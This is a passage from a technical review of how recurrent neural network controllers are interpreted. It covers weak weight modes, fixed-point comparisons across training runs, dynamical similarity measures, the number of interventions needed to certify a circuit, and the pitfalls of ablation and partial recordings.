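The contrast exaggerates the benefit of long paths. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so the recurrent weights need not resemble the ideal map even in a network that keeps the groups perfectly separate. A fairer comparison would use the two-step paths, which pass through the input and output weights but no recurrent ones. The result for multiplication is also weaker than it looks, because the effect of one mean on a product depends on the other means and averages out to zero across trials. The ideal map therefore contains only the first output, which is the first mean, and matching it is not evidence of how the network multiplies.

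In a more convincing test, the researchers gave networks a signal only at every other step, with pure noise in between. Paths whose length corresponded to the signal steps showed the four groups clearly, while the others showed at most a faint trace of them. The researchers could thus tell from the weights which time steps the network used.

The measure ignores the nonlinearity. If the memory unit in the example follows the tanh rule and its activity is near 0.9, it passes on only 19 percent of a small change, and the summed effect of a lasting change falls from 2 to about 0.21. Sharma and colleagues also rescale the weights so that the largest eigenvalue is 0.8, which would raise the memory unit's self-connection in the example from 0.5 to 0.8. Such errors may be tolerable over five steps, but they compound in longer tasks. For a controller, the matrix would also have to include the environment.

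### What the weaker parts of the weights do

Low-rank models and latent circuits describe the strongest patterns in a network and leave out the rest. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) investigated what the rest does in a closed-loop controller. Their agent moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward if it stops between 95 and 105. It observes its speed, which varies randomly, but not its position. On half the trials, a cue marks the reward zone. On the others, the agent has to work out its position by adding up its speed over time.

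The main network has 512 ReLU units and learned by reinforcement. Hawes and Nolan split its recurrent weights into 512 rank-one matrices, called modes, using singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers σ are the strengths of the modes, in decreasing order. The first two modes were on average about five times as strong as the mean of the others. Activity in these two modes tracked the agent's position, and their directions closely matched the first two principal components.

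These components also control the agent's behaviour. When the researchers held them at the values for a place in or just before the reward zone, the agent stopped all along the track. When they held them at the values for places far from the zone, it never stopped.

The results so far are what low-rank theory would suggest, but the strongest modes alone did not make the agent precise. Hawes and Nolan rebuilt the recurrent weights from only the strongest modes and left everything else unchanged. Five modes were enough to earn more than 75 percent of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but earning more than 99 percent took at least 224. At half the usual speed, a network with 128 modes earned no rewards without the cue.

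To find out what the weaker modes contribute, the researchers changed the agent's speed for a single step. The position estimate in the first two modes was wrong at first, by an amount that depended on the speed and the position. The full network corrected most of the error at the next step, but the error remained if they reduced the network to two modes just before the correction. When they removed the inputs from weaker modes to either of the first two, the agent earned no rewards on trials without a cue. Most of these inputs were weak, and the correction came from many of them together.

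An agent in a two-dimensional maze gave similar results. With 64 modes, the agent earned as many rewards as it did with the full network, but it took less efficient routes and its position was harder to decode.

These experiments show that this network relies on its weaker modes, but not that the task requires them. A network trained from the start with only five modes might learn to be precise in another way. Removing modes also changes the average input to each ReLU unit, so some of the damage may come from units that switch on or off at the wrong time. Readjusting the units' constant offsets after each cut would show how much of the damage this causes. The researchers kept modes in order of strength, so some of the 224 may be included only because they are stronger than a mode that matters.

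For this agent, a plot of the first two principal components correctly shows the position estimate, but not the correction that keeps it accurate. Hawes and Nolan also found that the agent needed 15 components to earn more than 99 percent of the rewards at familiar speeds, and more than 35 components to do so at new speeds. The sixth component accounted for only 4.1 percent of the variance, yet holding it at zero reduced rewards by 93 percent on trials without a cue.

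The leading components can even misrepresent the output. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to produce a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue. When the output weights were small, the first two components reproduced 99 percent of the variance in the output. When the output weights were large, they reproduced only 0.5 percent, and it took eight components to reach 90 percent, although five captured 90 percent of the variance in the activity. In the first two components of the network with large output weights, the activity rotated in the same direction for both cues.

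The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions a phase portrait needs. A better test is to hold the components left out of the portrait at their averages while the controller runs, and check that it still performs well, including in conditions absent from training.

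## Whether findings hold across training runs and can be checked

Most of the findings so far come from one trained network or a few. If researchers retrain the same architecture from different random weights, the new network may perform equally well, but the phase portrait or circuit found in the first may not apply to it. Networks can have different circuits but the same dynamics, since many weight matrices produce the same flow. The evolved models of worm steering, for example, followed the same rule using different neurons. Larger comparisons show that the dynamics can also differ, especially when the task allows more than one solution.

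### The same fixed points in different networks

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison with encouraging results. It covered three tasks: remembering three bits, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals depending on context. For each task, the researchers trained 2,880 networks, using 30 random seeds for every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights.

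The researchers compared the geometry of two networks' activity by keeping the components that held about 95 percent of the variance and finding the linear combinations that correlated best between the networks. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. The measure was also a poor indicator of function, since in the context task trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks.

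They compared dynamics by turning each network's fixed points into a graph. They started the network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it went, which gave the probability of moving from one point to another. For the three-bit memory, the graphs were very similar across architectures and had the same kind of arrangement that Sussillo and Barak had found. In the sine-wave task, each frequency had a single fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and its eigenvalues roughly matched that frequency. In the context task, every architecture formed an approximate line attractor, but plain networks used one eigenvalue near 1 while gated networks used many.

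The agreement is partly due to the method, which can only compare networks with equal numbers of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number, which were less than 10 percent of the total but included the clearest exceptions. The tasks also limit how much the networks can differ, because a network that must hold any of eight memories until the next pulse arrives needs about eight stable states.

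Networks with the same graph can respond differently to disturbances. Reducing the one-unit memory's weight from 2 to 1.2 leaves its graph unchanged but moves the stable points from ±0.96 to ±0.66. A small deviation then keeps 68 percent of its size at each step instead of 17 percent, so the memory recovers more slowly. A smaller push can also flip it.

### Measuring how far solutions differ

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured variation between training runs at three levels. They trained 3,400 networks, typically 50 for each version of a task, and stopped training each one when its error reached a set level. The tasks were remembering several bits, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction.

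For behaviour, they made the delay or the whole trial twice as long as in training and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which fits a linear rule x(t+1) = A x(t) to each network's activity after adding extra variables that make a nonlinear system easier to approximate. The distance between two networks is

min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖,

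where C can be any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For weights, they used the same kind of distance between recurrent matrices but allowed only a renumbering of the units.

The last two measures can give different results even for networks of two units. In one network, the only connection is from unit 1 to itself, with weight 2. In the other, all four weights are 1. Without tanh, each network doubles activity along one direction and erases it along the perpendicular direction. A 45-degree rotation turns one network's update rule into the other's, so the distance between their dynamics is zero. Renumbering the units cannot make the weights match, and the distance between the weights is 2.

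Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. This happened when the researchers added input and output channels and, in the pulse-comparison task, when they lengthened the delay or required an additional output. Behaviour on longer trials also became more consistent. Larger networks and penalties that simplified the weights reduced variation in both dynamics and weights. The result for dynamics supports Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's "contravariance principle", under which harder tasks have fewer solutions.

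This suggests that a description of one network's dynamics is more likely to apply to another network than a list of its connections is, at least on demanding tasks. However, the weight measure may exaggerate the difference. It counts every weight equally, including those that hardly affect the task, and it grows if all the weights grow. Two networks could also contain the same circuit in different directions of activity, like the two-unit pair, and still be far apart by this measure. None of the four tasks is a closed loop.

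### Two ways to wait

Networks can also solve the same task with different dynamics. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks trained with identical settings and sorted them into a few types. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), only some training runs produced networks that encoded information in the phase of an oscillation.

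*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. In its simplest task, a network starts in a given state, keeps its output at 0 during a delay and then switches it to 1 for a short response. The researchers trained a rank-two network of 100 units, whose motion could be drawn in a plane, with a delay of 75 milliseconds. The network failed to learn the task at a learning rate of 1. At 0.01, it learned a limit cycle that brought its state to the response region at the right time. At 0.0001, it learned to pass slowly through a region of nearly fixed points.

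During the trial, units became active one after another in both networks, and the outputs were equally good. Afterwards, the network with the limit cycle repeated the sequence, while the other settled into steady activity. No one could have told the networks apart from a recording that ended with the trial. The mechanism can also change within a single training run. One network first formed a line of slow points, which then curved and became a limit cycle.

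The learning rate matters because slow points are hard to tune. The researchers' simplified model is

dx/dt = x² + r,

where r is a small positive number. This equation describes the slow region that remains after a saddle-node bifurcation. Crossing it takes a time T = π/√r, so r must be about π²/T². A small change in r alters T by T³/(2π²) times that change. Suppose the training error equals the length of time for which the output is wrong. Each update then changes r by about the learning rate times T³, and this must be small compared with r itself, which is proportional to 1/T². The largest usable learning rate therefore falls as 1/T⁵, or as 1/T⁴ if the error is averaged over a trial whose length grows with T. Kurtkaya and colleagues derive exponents in the same range, from 4 to 5. Doubling the delay lowers the limit 16 to 32 times.

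They then trained about 80,000 networks without a rank restriction, most of them on a version of the task with two cues and two possible responses. The highest learning rate at which any solution appeared fell by a factor of about 6.5 each time the delay doubled (roughly the delay to the power −2.7). This limit falls less steeply than the one for slow points, so at long delays there is a range of learning rates where networks can learn a limit cycle but not slow points.

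A small change to the task had a similar effect. When the rank-two networks also had to keep their output at 0 for 30 milliseconds after the response, they mostly learned limit cycles, though they performed about as well as before. Researchers who add or omit such a quiet period for convenience may therefore change the mechanism they find. The difference would matter for a controller that ran longer than its training episodes, because a limit cycle could repeat an action that the task required only once.

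### Two ways to switch rhythm

Runs also differ at the level of individual units. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four frequency bands. Each network's output was the average activity of all its units, and training scored only the frequencies in that average.

When the networks switched from the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second) to the beta band (14 to 29), alpha had to disappear from the output. In seven networks, the units' alpha oscillations became much weaker. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating at alpha frequencies, but their phases shifted so that the oscillations cancelled in the average, just as sin t and −sin t add to zero. In one of these networks, the units' alpha oscillations nearly doubled on average while alpha vanished from the output. The scoring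 rule allowed both solutions, and the starting weights determined which one each network learned.

Other unit-level findings did hold across runs. In all 20 networks, the fastest third of the units, those with the shortest time constants, had the strongest connections among themselves. When the researchers froze the fastest 10 percent of the units at their average activity, the median power of the beta and gamma rhythms (gamma is 30 to 50 cycles per second) fell to nearly zero. Freezing the slowest 10 percent left 96 percent of the gamma power. Claims about a class of units therefore generalised better than claims about how units cancel or suppress a rhythm.

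The conclusion also depended on how the slow units were silenced. Setting them to zero, instead of freezing them, weakened the fast rhythms. The slow units don't need to oscillate for these rhythms to continue, but their average activity helps keep the network in the state where fast oscillations arise. An ablation study that only set units to zero might wrongly count the slow units among those that generate the fast rhythms.

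### Counting the units that carry a variable

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits more exactly in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They trained 30 gated recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a sequence of six binary digits and report after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were fully accurate.

To find the units that carried this information, the researchers let a network read three digits in one run and three in another. They copied the activity of chosen units from the second run into the first, then continued the first run with three more digits. The copy succeeded if the network's answer matched the second run's digits followed by the three added digits. Three sets of three digits give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 cases, so the researchers could calculate the exact success rate for every set of units. They defined the circuit's size as the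 number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeded a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.9, circuit size was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks with perfect accuracy can therefore differ in how widely they spread the information. These differences don't show that the networks used three different algorithms, because circuit size depends on the threshold. If the best pair of units succeeds in 89.9 percent of cases in one network and 90.1 percent in another, the pairs are almost equally effective, but the circuit sizes may be three and two. He and colleagues found that circuit size also changed during training while accuracy stayed the same. In versions of the language model GPT-2 that differed only in random seed, circuit size was always two components at a threshold of 0.9, but two or three at 0.95.

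A threshold of 0.9 is also less strict than it sounds. In half of the 512 cases, the two runs agree on whether the count so far is odd, so the correct answer is the same with or without the copy. If all of these cases succeed, a set of units can reach 0.9 overall by changing the answer in 80 percent of the other half, where a change is needed.

### What it costs to be sure

In a larger network, researchers have to estimate success rates from a sample of interventions. He and colleagues prove how many they need. They define a "certificate" as a rule for when to stop an experiment and accept a claim, with a probability of at most α of accepting a false one. The number of trials needed depends on D*, the average information each trial provides to distinguish the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, any rule that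 is sure to eventually accept the true claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average.

For the claim that some set of at most k units exceeds the threshold τ, only the best set matters. If its success rate is μ, then

D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the minimum works out as follows:

| Success rate of the best set | Minimum average number of interventions |
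| --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 180 |
| 0.91 | 5,200 |
| 0.901 | 540,000 |

When a success rate is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to check the claim. The researchers' practical tests needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum number of samples. Running a batch and reading off the success rate is much less safe. In the GPT-2 models, when a claim missed the threshold by half a percentage point, this method still accepted it 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

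Showing that no smaller circuit is sufficient takes more work, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set of units. A controller with 64 units has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 sets of three. In a closed loop, the researcher also has to do a separate run for each intervention.

Observing behaviour alone may not settle a claim, however many trials are run. He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network and a chain without recurrence that respond identically to every input at a chosen delay, so input-output trials at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

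### Comparing networks that receive different inputs

DSA compares how activity changes from step to step but ignores the input that helps drive it. For example, suppose one unit follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t). If the input u is independent from step to step, a fit of the form x(t+1) = a x(t) gives a = 0.5. If u changes slowly, keeping 90 percent of its value at each step and adding new noise, the same fit gives a = 0.97. The unit's memory then appears to last 28 steps instead of 1.4, although the unit has not changed. Two agents with identical networks could likewise look different if one stayed in the odour plume and the other flew out of it.

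InputDSA, which Huang and colleagues developed to deal with this problem, starts from recordings of both activity and input. It expands the activity into a longer list of variables, usually by adding earlier values, and fits

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t).

The matrix A describes the network's own dynamics and B describes how input enters. The method forms the list B, AB, A²B and so on, which gives the response to a brief input after one, two, three and more steps. It rotates one network's list to match the other's as closely as possible, and the remaining difference is the overall distance. With the same rotation, it can also compare the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately.

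Fitting A and B is harder when some units are not recorded. An input may reach a recorded unit late, through unrecorded units, and a simple fit then fails to separate the network's own dynamics from the effect of the input. InputDSA therefore uses past activity and inputs to estimate the hidden part of the state before fitting. In the simulated systems with two of 20 variables observed, this raised the score for grouping systems by their response to input from 0.19 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

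The researchers also tested substitutes for the true input in networks that controlled reaching movements. Distances between the networks' own dynamics stayed close to the correct ones even when the substitute was random numbers. This is reassuring for experiments where the input is unknown, but it suggests that accounting for the input made little difference to this part of the comparison.

Huang and colleagues followed their plume-tracking agents through training and found that the successful ones ended with similar responses to input while the failures became more varied, a pattern they compare to the "Anna Karenina principle". But the agents chose their own paths and so received different observations. An agent that rarely meets the plume provides little evidence of how its network responds to odour, and poor estimates of B could make failing agents look more varied than they are. Since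 the networks are available, researchers could replay the same observations to all of them and compare the responses.

Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, applied InputDSA to reservoir networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the part that takes their activity as input. They built 100 reservoirs with different connection patterns, some modelled on the modular structure of brains, and trained a policy on each to control simulated moving bodies. Returns varied widely, from 221 to 3,010 for a one-legged hopper. The distance between two reservoirs' structural measurements did not predict the difference between their returns.

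The ten best reservoirs had similar dynamics as measured by InputDSA, and the ten worst varied more. Mai and Clarke conclude that the task forces successful agents to converge. But training never changed the reservoirs' recurrent weights, so it cannot have made the reservoirs themselves converge. Either the best performers started with similar dynamics, or their successful policies led them through similar states and observations, which would make the fitted matrices similar. The same replay test would distinguish between these explanations.

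Two other weaknesses make the result tentative. Each reservoir had only one training run, so luck in training may account for some of the differences in return. Mai and Clarke also used the simpler fitting method, because the one designed for missing variables became unstable and produced distances above a million.

### Checking methods on systems with known workings

The best way to test whether a method gives correct explanations is to apply it to a system people already understand. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games as its behaviours and applied common neuroscience methods to its roughly 3,500 transistors.

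Removing certain single transistors stopped only one of the games from starting. Each of these transistors performs a simple operation that many programs can use, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have concluded that they were specialised for that game. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to a few components was not much more helpful. Some components matched real signals, such as the chip's clock, but they did not reveal how the processor carries out instructions.

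Jonas and Kording could record and remove every transistor, so complete access did not prevent these mistakes. The same mistakes are possible with a trained controller. If removing a unit makes an agent fail only at left turns, the unit may be dedicated to left turns, or it may hold an average level of activity that left turns require, as the slow units did for fast rhythms. Testing the unit in other situations would help distinguish these roles.

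In 2024 William Qian, Cengiz Pehlevan and colleagues simulated networks with known connections, recorded some of the units, and trained new networks to reproduce the recordings. The new networks matched the recorded activity, but because the recordings left out some units, they could contain attractors that the original networks lacked.

A model fitted to one unit's activity can suggest an attractor that the network doesn't have. In one example, each unit in a chain of 100 passes its activity to the next and keeps none, and all of them also excite one further unit, r, which has no connection to itself. After a pulse enters the chain, r stays active for 100 steps and then stops. An analyst who recorded only r and fitted r(t+1) = a r(t) would get a = 0.99, which looks almost like a line attractor. The network has no such attractor, and all its eigenvalues are zero. Briefly changing r's activity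 would reveal the error, because the change would vanish at the next step instead of fading over about 100 steps.

Recording every unit removes this error, and a researcher who knows the weights doesn't need to fit a model. They can calculate the Jacobians for the hidden state and the input exactly, and start the network from any state. Complete access also lets researchers distinguish mechanisms that produce identical recordings. In one network studied by He and colleagues, the recordings depended on two hidden units only through the product of their reliabilities, so values of 0.8 and 0.4 gave the same data as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the hidden units directly, even once, was enough to tell such cases apart.

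With a physical robot, however, researchers who have complete access to the network can still miss variables in the body, such as the stretch of a flexible joint. These variables can keep a sensor signal going in the same way that the chain kept r active. Researchers who fit a model to the network's activity alone could then attribute to the network a memory that is actually in the body. In a simulator, they can record the body's variables too.

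Low-variance directions that affect behaviour remain a problem even with full access to the network. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied linear networks that receive a pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay. When they penalised large weights, the best network held the pulse along one slowly decaying direction. When they penalised activity instead, the best networks were close to a chain with feedback, which kept the signal small for most of the delay and amplified it just before the output.

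A unit with little activity can still have a large effect on a network's output. Suppose one unit holds 0.1 and excites a second with a weight of 10, so the second reaches 1 at the next step, when the network gives its output. The second unit accounts for 99 percent of the summed squared activity, so an analyst might reasonably drop the first. But changing the first unit by 0.05 one step before the output changes the output by 0.5, while the same change to the second unit at that step has no effect. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, prove a related result for linear models of transformers. Unless the model's eigenvectors are at right angles, the directions with the most variance can't all match the directions that carry information from layer to layer.

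Ordinary training from small weights tends to produce networks in which the directions with the most variance also control the output. Qian and Pehlevan found that the most activity-efficient networks were also the most sensitive to internal noise, so noisy training should discourage extreme cases. It need not remove the mismatch between high-variance directions and those that control the output, because their best match to recordings from a mouse motor area combined resistance to noise with a moderate penalty on activity. Before leaving a direction out of a controller's phase portrait, researchers can push the hidden state along it at several moments and measure how much the later actions change.
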